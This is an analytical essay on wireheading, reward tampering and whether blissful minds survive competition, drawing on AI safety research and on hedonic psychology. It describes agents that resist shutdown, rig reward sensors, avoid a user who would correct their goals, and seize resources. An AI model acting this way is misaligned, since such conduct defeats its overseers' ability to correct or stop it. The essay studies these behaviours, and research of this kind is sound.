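A patient agent also needs foresight to defend itself. A program that repeats whatever has brought reward in the past will get maximum reward from its delusion box whatever it does, so it has no signal to learn from. It may do nothing while someone walks over to unplug it. Ring and Orseau's agent avoids this problem because it predicts what each action will lead to, including events it has never experienced.

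Even a patient agent with good foresight defends itself only if being switched off is worse, by its own standards, than staying on. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) proves that agents of the AIXI type treat death as a reward of 0 forever, even though they aren't explicitly programmed to. If rewards run from 0 to 1, death is the worst possible outcome. If the designer shifts the scale so that all rewards are negative, an agent that knows its environment will seek certain death when it can. A wirehead on a scale from −1 to 0 would set its reward to 0, the same value it gives death, so it would have no reason to resist being switched off.

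In the *Simpleton Gambit* (AlexMennen, 2020), a thought experiment with a similar lesson, an agent can get more reward than it could in any other way by giving up its ability to act. A utility-maximising agent accepts. Ring and Orseau's simpleton gets no reward, so their agent fights to avoid becoming one. If the simpleton kept the full reward, the same agent would have no reason to stay alert.

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, find the same split in agents that rewrite their goals. In their example, a chess-playing agent discovers a bug that lets it replace its goal with one that every situation satisfies perfectly. They prove that an agent will make this change if it judges the future by the goals it will have then. In the worst case, it afterwards cares only about surviving to enjoy its false success, and could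 be hard to stop. In a milder case, it doesn't care whether anyone shuts it down. They leave open which of these happens, but it seems to depend on whether the new goal still counts as satisfied when the agent is off. If it doesn't, the agent has to prevent shutdown.

### Whether a survivor still loses ground

Suppose a wirehead defends itself competently but never expands. Its shrinking share of the world's resources doesn't reduce its reward, but its rivals may eventually become strong enough to break in.

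An advantage in defence delays the wirehead's defeat by less than one might expect. If the wirehead stays the same size and a rival that starts out equal grows by 5% a year, compounding continuously, the rival grows tenfold every 46 years, so each tenfold improvement in defence adds only 46 years of safety. If an attacker needs a thousand times the defender's resources to win, the wirehead is safe for about 138 years, and if it needs a million times, for about 276. The wirehead is permanently safe only if something, such as a limit on space, stops the rival from growing before it reaches the necessary size.

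A wirehead that looks centuries ahead would see this and grow too. Its bliss could take almost no resources, since it only has to hold a number at 1, so it might keep up with rivals that feel no bliss. By the definition used so far, it would then be a productive competitor. Its weakness would be the resources it needs for security. If it used a tenth of its income for fortifications that its rivals did without, it would fall behind just as if it had used that tenth for bliss. It might also be reluctant to copy itself, since it values only its own survival and each copy would be a potential rival.

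A survival agent could also make worse decisions than its rivals. Ring and Orseau argue that it will stop exploring in some environments. If an action deletes its program for a single step, the agent may conclude that the action is always harmful and never try it again, even if the action later becomes safe and useful. Rivals that kept experimenting would find opportunities that the agent missed.

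Martin and colleagues identify the opposite error. An AIXI-type agent that takes risks and survives becomes more and more confident that its environment is safe, however dangerous it really is, because the only evidence that could correct it is its own death. A wirehead that had survived many small attacks might therefore prepare too little for the next one.

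## The case that agents with goals about the world do not wirehead

A wirehead that builds a fortress around its sensors cares only about its own reward, and many AI researchers doubt that capable agents would be like this. A world-directed goal is about the state of the world rather than the agent's inputs or reward. Faking the reward does nothing to achieve such a goal, so an agent that had one and understood this would leave its reward alone.

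### Judging a change before making it

Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argues that almost all advanced AI systems would protect their goals from modification and their measures of success from corruption. His example, which Yampolskiy quotes, is a chess machine whose goal is to win as many games as it can. The machine keeps a count of its wins in memory and could raise the count directly. But it predicts that it would then spend its time adding to the counter instead of playing chess. Because that outcome is bad by its present standard, it plays chess.

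Whether an agent wireheads depends on how the designer words its goal. Omohundro (2009) accepts in *AGI-08 Talk* that a machine whose goal is to make the counter as large as possible would have no reason to play. Tomasik suggests that, roughly, a wirehead judges an action by the standards it will have afterwards, while an agent that resists wireheading uses the standards it has beforehand.

Suppose an agent's job is to repair bicycles. It can spend the day working, which repairs 10 bicycles and sets its reward register to 10, or it can tamper with the register, which repairs nothing but sets the register to 100. If it judges the options by what the register will read afterward, it tampers. But if it judges them by its present goal of repairing bicycles, it works, because tampering would repair none. It knows that tampering would set the register to 100, but it isn't trying to increase the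 register. If tampering would also end its interest in bicycles, and it had 1,000 working days left, it would count tampering as a loss of 10,000 repaired bicycles.

But an agent might care about both the register and the bicycles. Suppose it gives the register a weight *w* and bicycles the rest. A day's work is worth 10 by either measure and tampering is worth 100*w*, so the agent tampers if *w* is above 10%. If the register can hold a million, the threshold falls to 0.001%. A slight interest in reward is therefore safe only if reward has a low ceiling or if each extra point matters less than the one before.

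Omohundro also lists three cases in which an agent might want to change its goals:

- The goal might refer to itself, as when an agent wants its stored goal to have the value zero.
- The goal might take up so much memory that deleting unused parts is worthwhile.
- An agent in a conflict might give itself a real desire for revenge and show this to its opponents, so that they believe its threats.

The third case is the most relevant to competition. Haggstrom (2020) introduces a paper he wrote with the economist James Miller and Yampolskiy on how well Omohundro's theory holds up when an AI has to deal with other agents. Rivalry can evidently give an agent a reason to rewrite its goals, but adding a desire for revenge would make it a more dangerous opponent rather than an idle one.

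### Three formal versions

In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) defends an agent that infers a model of the world from its observations and then assigns a value to the world in that model. Switching on a delusion box improves the agent's observations, but the agent attributes the improvement to the box, so its model of the world outside the box stays the same, and so does the value. Hibbard gives a personal example. Methamphetamine addiction would make health and family stop mattering to Hibbard, who avoids the drug because they matter now.

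Hibbard's method assumes that the agent's model is accurate and that someone can write the utility function in terms of the model. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, point out that writing such a function may be very hard if the goal is vague, like making people happy, or if the model sits inside a neural network that its designers can't interpret.

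Everitt and Hutter therefore propose an agent that learns its goal by treating reward as evidence about a true utility function it doesn't know. This alone does not prevent wireheading, because the agent can fake the evidence. In their example, a chess agent assigns a 2/3 probability to losing being worth −1 and a 1/3 probability to losing being worth 1. A neutral position is worth 0 in either case. The agent could lose on purpose and fix its sensor to report 1. That report would fit only the theory that losing is good, so the agent would become certain that it is. It expects a value of 1 from this plan and 0 from a neutral position, so it cheats. Everitt and Hutter prove that, without a further restriction, an agent of this kind is equivalent to an ordinary reward-maximiser.

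Their solution is to restrict the agent's actions. For each outcome, the agent predicts both the reward its sensor will report and the reward the outcome deserves, given its beliefs about the true utility function. It may take an action only if the two predictions match. If it rigged its sensor, it would be certain of a report of 1, but it believes a loss has only a 1/3 chance of deserving 1, so it can't carry out the plan. It values a loss with an unaltered sensor at 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1, or −1/3, so it prefers the neutral position. The agent can still learn from reward, but it can't choose an action to convince itself of something.

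Everitt and Hutter tested this in a simulation with 20 states. An ordinary reward-maximiser always went to a state where a corrupted sensor reported the maximum reward. Under most settings, the restricted agent could choose only states where the sensor was accurate. But their proof covers only an agent that acts once and receives one reward. It also assumes that the two predictions agree whenever the sensor is accurate and that sensors go wrong only when the agent interferes with them. They leave open how to give a realistic agent beliefs that meet the first assumption.

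In a later analysis, Everitt and colleagues draw diagrams in which arrows run from causes to effects. An agent can have an incentive to tamper with something only if a chain of arrows runs from its actions, through that thing, to whatever it is maximising. A designer can remove the incentive by breaking the chain.

They illustrate this with a grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its user wants diamonds, but its reward function mistakenly favours rocks. If the agent passes the user's square, the user corrects the mistake. Two other squares let the agent itself change the rewards for rocks and diamonds. An ordinary reward-maximiser uses these squares to make both rocks and diamonds rewarding, and then collects both.

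Everitt and colleagues prevent wireheading by having the agent score its plans with its current reward function, even if that function will change later. There are two versions of this agent. One foresees that a new reward function would change its later behaviour, so it avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. The other plans as though it will always act on its current goal, so it has no reason to avoid the user. It accepts the correction when it passes the user, and then collects diamonds as intended.

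The analysis of the first agent depends on three assumptions: the reward function doesn't directly affect the world, it carries no information about how the world works, and it rewards only the state of the world, not its own settings. The analysis of the second agent needs only the first and third. The first assumption can easily fail among competitors. If others can inspect an agent's reward function, the agent may want to change it to convince them that it will cooperate.

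An agent can also falsify the information that goes into its reward function without changing the function itself. For example, a self-driving car might find a bug that makes its GPS show it has arrived, and stop driving. Much like Hibbard, Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding the agent for its beliefs about the world instead of its sensor readings. This works only if the reward function interprets those beliefs correctly and if observations sometimes reveal whether the agent has done the task.

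### Whether training produces goals about the world

In all three versions, the designers decide what the agent maximises. But developers who train an AI system don't choose its goals so directly, and they may not know what goals it has acquired.

Turner, who writes as TurnTrout, expects most of these goals to be about something other than reward, as with the litter-collecting program mentioned earlier. Turner's test for whether an agent's goal is reward is whether it would reliably choose reward without the task over the task without reward. In the litter example, a trainer presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to it, which were probably about rubbish and bins. Once the robot learns what the button does, it can predict that pressing the button itself would train it to press the button more and collect less rubbish. So it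 doesn't press the button, for the same reason that Omohundro's chess machine leaves the counter alone.

If the robot bumps into the button early in training, it will learn to press it. Turner therefore recommends keeping the button out of reach until the robot can foresee the consequences of pressing it, just as parents should keep cocaine away from a baby.

One objection is that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, so it should produce agents that want reward. Turner replies that evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but most people don't have this as their main aim. Selecting for reward also selects equally strongly for anything that always accompanies it. If the robot gets reward only when rubbish goes into the bin, a robot that wants rubbish in the bin scores as well as one that wants reward.

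The same point also counts against Turner, since training doesn't favour the robot that cares about bins either. Everitt and Hutter note that the theory "my goal is to receive high reward" always fits the rewards an agent has observed, whether or not it has tampered with them. Rewards alone can't rule the theory out, so the outcome depends on which goal the agent learns more easily, which will vary between systems.

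Whether an agent wireheads also depends on how it makes decisions. Gwern argues that many learning algorithms do aim at reward, and Turner agrees that AIXI would, because it explicitly searches for the actions that lead to the most reward. Turner suspects that the deciding factor is how much of an agent's computation consists of searching for good actions as it runs, rather than following habits it acquired in training. Capable agents could therefore still wirehead, because planning far ahead helps an agent compete, and an agent that plans by predicted reward will want to control its reward.

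Turner has since given up the argument that an agent would acquire other goals before it had any idea of reward, as children come to love their friends long before they learn about the brain. A language model is trained on a vast amount of text before reward training begins, so it may already have a concept of reward and thoughts about it that reward training could strengthen. In a later essay, Turner considers reward-seeking more likely than before, partly because models' training text may include the claim that clever AIs always want reward. Turner still predicts that ordinary training will not produce a system that tampers with its reward and chooses reward over the task more than 70% of the time.

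Turner's original essay also contains an awkward example. Turner thinks most people would choose the pleasure of pizza without the pizza over pizza without the pleasure, unless they were very hungry, so most people fail Turner's test when the choice is about pizza. But they might answer differently if choosing between their children's safety and a feeling that their children were safe.

### Why animals are partly protected

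Tomasik suggests several reasons why evolved animals rarely wirehead, though the account is speculative.

Animals can't directly change their own beliefs. An animal feels relief when it believes that a predator has gone, but it can't produce that belief at will, because no nerves run from the parts of its brain that control decisions to the connections that store the belief. People can get around this by joining a group that they expect to convert them, but this is slow and uncertain. Yampolskiy notes that Douglas Lenat built a similar barrier into his program Eurisko by separating the code that assigned rewards from the code that Eurisko could change. He did this after Eurisko changed its rules one night so that making no errors counted as much as making discoveries, then met its new goal by doing nothing until morning.

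Boredom and diminishing returns are a second kind of protection. A tenth meal does less for an animal's survival than the first, so evolution makes it less rewarding. Tomasik points out that without such a limit, an animal might exploit a single source of reward until it died of thirst or exhaustion. These limits also keep a small interest in reward from taking over, as it did in the example of the register that could hold a million.

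Many animals also care about others. Tomasik models a person's goals as a weighted sum of people's happiness, with weights of 1 for the person, 0.5 each for two children and a brother, 0.3 for a spouse and 0.1 for a best friend. Suppose everyone's happiness is 5 out of 10, and the person can enter a machine that raises their own to 10 by creating a permanent illusion of a perfect life. If the others would each lose 3 points, the weighted loss is 1.9 × 3, or 5.7, which exceeds the person's gain of 5, so the person stays out. If they would each lose only 2 points, the loss is 3.8 and the person goes in. This protection against wireheading weakens if someone else can look after the family.

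Technology can also give an animal direct access to its reward. A wire in the brain can produce reward without changing the animal's beliefs, and it might bypass boredom as well. So the rarity of wireheading among animals is weak evidence of what minds would do if they could edit themselves.

Human behaviour is also a problem for Omohundro's theory. *AI prediction case study 5* points out that many people make no effort to become more rational, and that some sacrifice their mental abilities for other pleasures. If AIs can have any motivation that a human can have, some of them should be just as careless. Yampolskiy argues that people have no explicit goal to protect, so those without a strong commitment have little to lose by wireheading. But the evidence for this is mainly examples like Gandhi and Mother Teresa, and many addicts do have strong commitments, such as love for their children.

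### Mistakes, and goals that favour bliss

Even an agent that wants to protect its goals can make a mistake. Yampolskiy imagines an agent that predicts the effect of changing itself with 99% accuracy. If it made trillions of such decisions every second, it would go wrong almost at once. This seems too pessimistic, because an agent that knew its error rate could change itself less often or check its work. With a 1% chance of error per change, it has about a 37% chance of making 100 changes without a mistake. If a second, independent check catches 99% of errors, the chance rises to about 99%. But checks are often not independent, because a flaw in the agent's model of itself could cause errors in both the original prediction and the check.

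Hibbard replies that agents with bad models will run into simpler problems before they wirehead. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hairdryer won't live long enough to do so. This is reasonable for large errors about the world, but an agent could understand pistols perfectly and still misunderstand its own motives.

A more basic limitation is that some goals favour wireheading. Everitt and Hutter show that a utility function can itself refer to the reward signal. An agent with that goal, or a patient hedonist, would judge tampering by its present standards, as Omohundro recommends, and approve. Omohundro's argument therefore shows that a careful agent won't abandon its goals for bliss by mistake, but it doesn't rule out careful agents whose goal is bliss.

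Resisting wireheading also doesn't make an agent's goals good. The rock collector avoids the one person who could correct it, and Everitt and colleagues say their methods leave open how to specify a good reward. Omohundro expects a carelessly designed chess robot to steal resources and resist being turned off, like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". Such a robot would be dangerous because it doesn't wirehead, which would leave it idle and with no use for stolen resources.

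### When the competitors already resist

When Tomasik asked the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber whether AIs were likely to wirehead, Schmidhuber answered that the ones that didn't would be the ones to survive. Yampolskiy also expects competition to favour AIs that don't wirehead, at least among those at or below human level, since a superintelligent AI might be a singleton, with no competitors.

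Agents that resist wireheading can take over even if they are rare at first, like the one-in-a-billion abstainers described earlier. But if careful design or ordinary training already makes nearly every capable agent resistant, there would be few blissful minds for competitors to displace. Any that did appear would face rivals that were unlikely to wirehead themselves.

These rivals might still be happy. If a change made the bicycle repairer feel wonderful and left its output at 10 bicycles a day, its present goal would give it no reason to refuse. If the change reduced its output by even one bicycle a day, it would refuse unless it also cared about how it felt.

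## The case that a mind can be happy and still work

The bicycle repairer can feel wonderful and still work because its feelings play no part in its decisions. People and other animals are harder to make happier without disrupting their work, because feelings guide much of what they do. Pearce thinks a mind guided by feelings could feel good all the time and still work, provided it feels better when things go well than when they go badly.

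### Happy people as evidence

Pearce's main evidence is that some people already have a high hedonic baseline and still think clearly, keep their friends and pursue goals. He also points to twin studies in which genes account for 40 to 60% of the differences in long-term wellbeing. So genetic changes could, in principle, give many more people the temperament that the happiest have now.

This is good evidence that a high average mood is compatible with work. It is weaker evidence that someone with no bad feelings at all could work, because even very cheerful people feel pain when they burn a hand and grief when a friend dies.

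Pearce accepts that the plan could go wrong if a genetic change increased liking but removed wanting, because the resulting creature would enjoy itself but have no motivation to do anything. He counts this as wireheading in the bad sense, so the change would have to leave wanting intact.

But Pearce denies that raising a mind's baseline happiness is like an AI hacking its reward. The AI exploits a gap between what its designers want and what they measure. Nobody designed human feelings to measure anything, so Pearce sees no gap to exploit. This may answer the charge that engineered happiness is fake, but it does little to show that engineered minds would survive selection. A mind whose feelings no longer distinguish food from poison will die, even if nobody designed its feelings to make that distinction.

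### Adding a constant to every reward

The simplest model of a raised baseline adds the same number to every reward. In *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?* (2014), Tomasik proves that this doesn't change the best course of action for an agent with a fixed lifespan. If the agent lives for *T* steps and tries to maximise the sum of its rewards, adding *c* to each reward adds *Tc* to the sum for every plan.

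The result also holds for an agent that runs forever and discounts later rewards by a factor *γ* per step. The constant then adds *c*/(1 − *γ*) to the value of every plan, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) restates. If *γ* is 0.9 and *c* is 10, every plan gains 100.

However, the proof fails if the agent can affect how long it runs. Suppose a task gives a reward of −1 per step forever, and the agent can leave for an exit worth 0. With *γ* at 0.9, the task is worth −1/(1 − 0.9), or −10, so the agent leaves. If its designer adds 10 to the reward for each step, the task is worth 9/(1 − 0.9), or 90. The exit is still worth 0, so the agent stays forever.

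Raising a mind's baseline reward could stop it from finishing its work. A delivery robot that loses 1 point per step until it hands over a parcel, after which its rewards stop, will take the shortest route. If 10 points are added to each step on the road, the robot does best by driving around forever and never delivering. The remedy is to add 10 points to each step after delivery as well. The robot then gets 10 points per step once it has delivered and only 9 while driving, so it takes the shortest route again. A raised baseline therefore has to cover rest and finished work as well as the work itself.

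Adding a constant reward to every step of an agent's life may make it too cautious, because the added reward stops when the agent dies. Suppose an agent that earns 1 per step can take a gamble that doubles its income but has a 40% chance of killing it. With a discount factor *γ* of 0.9, the gamble is worth 0.6 × 20 = 12 and refusing is worth 10, so the agent accepts. After the designer adds 10 to every step, the gamble is worth 0.6 × 120 = 72 and refusing is worth 110. The happier agent therefore refuses, although a large population of agents that took such gambles would increase its total income by 20%.

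Tomasik mentions a rarer exception, in which the world responds to the reward itself. If a robot prints out its latest reward and a roboticist smiles at positive numbers and frowns at negative ones, shifting its rewards changes what happens to the robot. Similarly, people might treat a visibly happy worker differently from a miserable one who does the same job.

### Whether contentment stops a mind from exploring

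The proof is about the best plan, but an agent first has to find that plan. *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (2022) reports that shifting every reward by the same amount changes how agents learn, even though it shouldn't change which plan is best. Lowering every reward made agents explore more, and raising them all made agents stick more closely to what they knew.

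For example, suppose an agent has ten possible actions and starts by estimating the value of each at 0. It tries one whose reward is 1. If its designer has added 10 to every reward, the agent receives 11, and the nine untried actions look much worse, so it may never try them. If the designer has subtracted 10, the agent receives −9, and every untried action looks better than the one it just took.

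Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, tested a similar idea in small simulated mazes. An ordinary agent received 1 for reaching food, 0 for an empty square and −1 for poison. A comparing agent received the same rewards minus a fixed aspiration level, so an empty square gave it a negative reward. Other agents habituated, subtracting the reward they had come to expect. Dubey and colleagues scored all the agents by the original, unadjusted rewards.

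In a 7-by-7 maze where the agent could stay with the food after finding it, the comparing agent averaged 2,097 points over 2,500 steps, while the ordinary agent averaged 1,322. The gap was wider when the food moved every 1,250 steps. Over 5,000 steps, the ordinary agent scored 840, the habituating agent 1,483 and the comparing agent 2,669, while an agent that both habituated and compared scored 2,846.

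A corridor of four squares shows why the ordinary agent did so badly when the food moved. After many visits, the ordinary agent would value the food's square at 100, the comparing agent at 5, and the agent that also habituated at about 1. When the food disappeared, the ordinary agent had much more to unlearn, so it kept waiting at the empty square.

In these simulations, both too much contentment and too much ambition were harmful. With an aspiration level of −0.1, an agent gets a small reward from every empty square and will probably never find the food. In one larger maze, eating sent an overly ambitious agent back to the start, and it had learned such a low value for the start that it began to avoid the food.

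These results are a problem for Pearce, but perhaps not a serious one. The reward-shifting paper finds that a shift has the same effect as changing the agent's starting estimates. A designer who raised the rewards could therefore raise the estimates to match, so that untried actions looked as attractive as before. This fix may be incomplete, because Dubey and colleagues report that the benefit of comparison doesn't come only from optimistic starting estimates.

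A better reason for optimism comes from another of their experiments, in which agents chose repeatedly among ten options with random payoffs. The comparing agent with the best schedule of rising aspirations scored 4,796, against 4,384 for the ordinary agent. But a standard algorithm that tracks its own uncertainty, and favours options it has little information about, scored 4,876 without any aspiration level. It lost its lead when the experimenters shuffled the payoffs halfway through, because it isn't designed for a changing world. Still, dissatisfaction seems to be most useful to simple learners that don't track their own uncertainty. A capable mind could explore because it expected to learn something, without having to be dissatisfied.

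### A signal with a limited range

Rayo and Becker (2007), in *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness*, give another reason why evolution might have made lasting happiness difficult. They treat happiness as a measuring instrument that an animal uses to rank its options. Their example is a hunter-gatherer who decides where to look for fruit and feels more or less happy with the result.

A brain can produce only a certain range of happiness, and it can't tell two options apart if the difference in expected happiness is too small. Suppose happiness runs from 0 to 1 and the smallest noticeable difference is 0.01. If the scale has to cover harvests from 0 to 1,000 pieces of fruit, a forager can't distinguish harvests that differ by fewer than ten pieces. If it covers only harvests from 450 to 550, the forager can notice a difference of one piece.

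The scale therefore works best when it is concentrated on the outcomes that are likely now and moves when circumstances change. Rayo and Becker compare this to the eye's pupil widening in the dark. In the simplest version of their model, the best arrangement gives full happiness if the harvest reaches the level that a good decision should produce, and none if it falls short. After a run of good harvests, the standard rises. If it didn't, every decision would look about equally good and the forager could no longer choose well. Neighbours' harvests also affect the standard, because they help to separate good decisions from good weather.

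As a result, the forager is equally happy on average in every period, however rich it becomes, and only luck makes it more or less happy than that.

In this model, a forager in constant bliss can only choose at random, because every option produces the same happiness. With perfect perception, the forager would choose correctly on any scale where happiness rose with the harvest, but not on a flat one.

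Gradients of bliss, in which a mind's happiness varies but always stays pleasant, do better than constant bliss because the model doesn't require the lowest level to hurt. The hedonic treadmill would still return the forager to a baseline, but that baseline would be pleasant.

But raising the bottom of the happiness scale may compress feelings near an upper limit. If the brain can't produce anything above 1, and a designer raises the bottom from 0 to 0.9, only a tenth of the range is left. With the same perception, the forager can then distinguish about ten levels of happiness instead of a hundred. To avoid this loss, the designer would have to raise the ceiling or sharpen the forager's perception, and Rayo and Becker expect that either would use extra resources. A digital mind that stores its rewards as numbers might have plenty of room for more levels.

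### Moving between kinds of pleasure

Gómez-Emilsson (2016) proposes avoiding the low points of the hedonic treadmill by varying the kind of pleasure. *Wireheading Done Right* distinguishes three kinds: fast euphoria, such as excitement and drive; slow euphoria, which is closer to deep relaxation; and spiritual euphoria, which concerns how someone sees life as a whole.

Gómez-Emilsson thinks that a mind with only one of these kinds of euphoria would lose to more productive competitors. Fast euphoria reinforces whatever a person is doing, so they may repeat one pleasant task for hours. It also makes the present feel like all that matters, so they won't save for retirement. Too much slow euphoria makes people less productive, and spiritual euphoria can change their beliefs in ways that make ordinary work difficult.

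The proposed solution is to rewire the brain so that each kind of pleasure wears off and makes the next one easier to feel. Two imaginary people, Leona and Link, work with intense enthusiasm in the morning, explore strange and creative states of mind in the afternoon, and relax blissfully at night. They always feel good but never want to stay in one state too long.

This deals with the real danger that a self-stimulator will get stuck. But Leona and Link can't learn much from their pleasure alone about whether their work is going well, because it depends partly on the time of day. Gómez-Emilsson recognises that they need more than pleasure to compete, and includes an accurate model of the physical and social world among the necessary traits.

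The afternoons also slow growth. If they take up a third of the working day and earn nothing, Leona and Link grow at about 3.3% a year while a rival who works all day grows at 5%. Gómez-Emilsson answers that the afternoons can earn money, because people already pay a great deal to feel better and would buy new ways of doing so. He admits that this works only while there are customers. A "pure replicator", as he uses the term, is a mind that doesn't care how anyone feels, itself included, and puts everything into surviving and reproducing. Pure replicators would have no use for what Leona and Link sell, so the plan protects happy minds only as long as minds that value happiness control much of the economy.

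### If behaviour is the same, is the pain still there?

The constant-shift result may be weaker evidence than it seems that a mind can be happy and still work. The computer scientist Lenhart Schubert, whose lecture notes Tomasik quotes, imagines raising all of a robot's negative rewards until they are positive. If the robot's behaviour doesn't change, it will still yell for help when injured. In that case, Schubert writes, "it seems that the pain would not have been banished after all".

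Tomasik agrees that a minus sign in a program can't separate suffering from happiness. A computer stores negative numbers as strings of zeros and ones, just like positive ones. This functionalist argument assumes that what a mental state is depends on what it does. On that assumption, a shift that changes nothing the mind does, inside or out, doesn't change how the mind feels.

Another of Schubert's examples shows that replacing punishments with rewards one at a time doesn't work. A robot that enjoys repairing its injuries will injure itself to have more to repair, and one that enjoys escaping injury will look for danger. Shifting every reward by the same amount avoids both problems, but only because it leaves the robot's preferences unchanged.

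*A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2015) also starts from the fact that adding a constant to every reward makes no real difference to the agent. It therefore defines happiness by how events compare with what the agent expected, and proves that an agent that fully understands its world has an average happiness of zero whatever it does. On this definition, a mind that knew about its raised baseline would be no happier for it on average. This seems too strict for human pleasure, since people can still enjoy a holiday they have long expected.

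Tomasik considers several other ways to tell pleasure from pain. One possibility is that an experience is good if the agent prefers it to having no experience. A shift could then matter for an agent that can end its life, but Tomasik objects that pleasure and pain would still feel different to someone who knew exactly when they would die. Another possibility is that an agent tries to escape pain and seeks pleasure, although seeking food is hard to separate from escaping hunger. The difference may instead come from the separate brain systems that handle reward and punishment, or from other brain activity at the time.

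Pearce would probably reply that the plan is to change the brain systems that produce liking, not to relabel the numbers. People with different baselines do behave differently, as Tomasik observes of people with depression. A happier person might take a hand off a hot stove as quickly as a less happy one, but without screaming or dreading the kitchen for a week afterwards. Their behaviour would differ, but they would be equally good at avoiding burns.

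This reply is reasonable, but it loses the proof's guarantee. Selection can't act on a change that leaves behaviour the same, but such a change may not make anyone happier. If a change makes someone happier by altering what they do, the proof no longer applies, and the new behaviour could help or hurt them in competition. Someone who never dreads the kitchen might cook more often or burn themselves more often, and we would need evidence to know which.

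### A woman who feels very little pain

*Microdeletion in a FAAH pseudogene identified in a patient* (Habib, Okorokov and colleagues, 2019) describes a Scottish woman who came to doctors' attention at 66, when she needed nothing stronger than paracetamol after a hand operation that normally hurts a great deal. A year earlier, she had rated her pain after a hip replacement at 0 out of 10 every time except once, when she rated it 1.

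She also scored 0, the lowest possible score, on standard questionnaires for anxiety and depression. She said she never panicked, even in a recent road accident. She lived with her husband, had two grown-up children, and was fit, active, talkative and optimistic.

But she had missed a lot of injuries. She often smelled her own flesh burning before she noticed a burn, and she had broken a wrist without pain. Her hip arthritis was severe by the time she had surgery, yet it had never hurt. She also reported long-standing memory lapses, such as forgetting words mid-sentence. Her wounds healed quickly and left little scarring, which probably made her injuries less harmful.

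Habib and colleagues trace her condition to a combination of two genetic differences. One is a common variant that weakens FAAH, an enzyme that breaks down anandamide, a natural substance that acts on the same receptors as cannabis. The other is a small deletion in a neighbouring gene, which they named FAAH-OUT. She had about 70% more anandamide in her blood than four other people did. Her son has the deletion without the variant and is partly insensitive to pain, while her mother and daughter lack the deletion and feel pain normally.

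The common variant has a milder effect by itself. In *FAAH rs324420 Polymorphism*, a study of about 900 women having breast cancer surgery, the 72 with two copies were less sensitive to cold pain than the others. Trials of drugs that block FAAH have failed, so there may be no simple way to reproduce her condition. *Molecular basis of FAAH-OUT-associated human pain insensitivity* also reports changes in the activity of other genes, including some involved in anxiety and in the body's own opioids.

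Her case shows that a person can have very little pain or anxiety and still raise a family and reach old age, but it doesn't show that this is harmless. She had modern surgery for her hip, and a forager with the same condition might have been unable to walk. People with similar genes who died young from injuries they didn't notice would be unlikely to appear in a medical journal.

She is also an imperfect example of what Pearce proposes. With gradients of bliss, a burned hand would feel worse than an unhurt one, so she would pull it away. She had largely lost that difference and had to rely on smell to notice burns. Her low anxiety is closer to the proposal, because she could evidently recognise danger without panicking. But her doctors measured the absence of distress, not constant pleasure. And one woman with two children can't show whether a population like her would grow more slowly than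 its neighbours.

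## The case for containing bliss by saving, scheduling and agreement

Even if intense pleasure gets in the way of work, a mind might keep up with its rivals by controlling when it gets pleasure and how much. It could save first and enjoy itself later, earn its pleasure by working, accept a ration, or make an agreement that stops rivals from exploiting its leisure.

### Saving first

A patient hedonist can copy its most successful rival until the competition is over, and only then spend its wealth on pleasure. *The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) introduced a general version of this idea to discussions of AI, under a name taken from the mathematics of games. The assumption is that for any strategy an AI with bad goals could use to shape the distant future, a similarly sized group of people has a matching strategy that gains about as much "flexible influence", meaning power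 that can later serve any purpose.

In *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a utilitarian competing with an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. Both gather resources in the same way, and they differ only at the end, when one makes happy minds and the other makes paperclips. A hedonist could also gather resources first and make bliss at the end. Its plans for the end should hinder it very little along the way. If carrying the instruction "make pleasure later" slowed a space probe by one part in a billion, the probe would fall one light year behind over a journey of a billion light years.

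Christiano argued earlier, in *Why might the future be good?* (2013), that selection favours patience above all. Patient investors end up with most of the wealth, and people who care about the government of the next century use their influence to shape it instead of to win today. On this view, minds that pursue bliss can survive selection if they are willing to wait for it. But Christiano also expects narrow preferences about what happens to oneself to die out, because people who have such preferences have no reason to provide for a future they won't be in. A hedonist therefore has to live a very long time or care about the pleasure of its successors.

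Christiano gives two reasons why history doesn't look like this. First, animals rarely plan backwards from a distant goal, so they had to evolve a direct taste for the things that help them multiply. Similarly, organisations that value expansion for its own sake seem to expand more easily than those that want it for some further purpose. Second, people can't pass on their values accurately. A charitable foundation, for example, has to hire new staff, who gradually pull its values back towards everyone else's. Machines might overcome both problems, but a commenter on the essay objects that a machine that plans ahead and keeps its values fixed may be less efficient than rivals built in other ways.

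Saving also protects only the resources that someone saves. Christiano accepts that AIs may get a one-time advantage if they care more about the long term than people do. The researcher Wei Dai replies that even this could lose much of the future's potential value. Suppose hedonists and their rivals start with equal wealth, but only a tenth of the hedonists' wealth belongs to those willing to wait. Once the other hedonists have spent theirs, the hedonists' share of the total falls from half to about 9% and stays there.

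The hedonist starts to fall behind its rivals only when it begins to spend. Suppose its pleasure is proportional to its spending, its wealth earns 5% a year, and it discounts future pleasure by 1% a year. By waiting a year, it turns 100 units of pleasure into 105, which it values at about 104 today, so it waits. The same reasoning applies each year until returns fall below 1%, when it should start spending. A rival that doesn't discount future pleasure will keep investing after that. If the two are equally rich when the hedonist begins to live off its returns, and the rival's wealth then doubles before growth stops, the rival ends up with two-thirds of the total.

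This matters only if the rival can take what the hedonist has. Assadi suggests that groups with uncompetitive values could compete hard at first and turn to those values once they were safe. The expansion of the universe might eventually make them safe by cutting groups of galaxies off from one another, but that will take tens of billions of years.

Others expect safety much sooner. One commenter on Carlsmith's talk puts the chance that space favours defenders at about 80%, because attackers have to travel so far and whoever arrives first can prepare. But the commenter adds that the most efficient structures for using a star's energy may be too large to dodge an attack. A civilisation devoted to bliss would presumably want those structures. Carlsmith is surprised by how confident people are that defenders will have the advantage.

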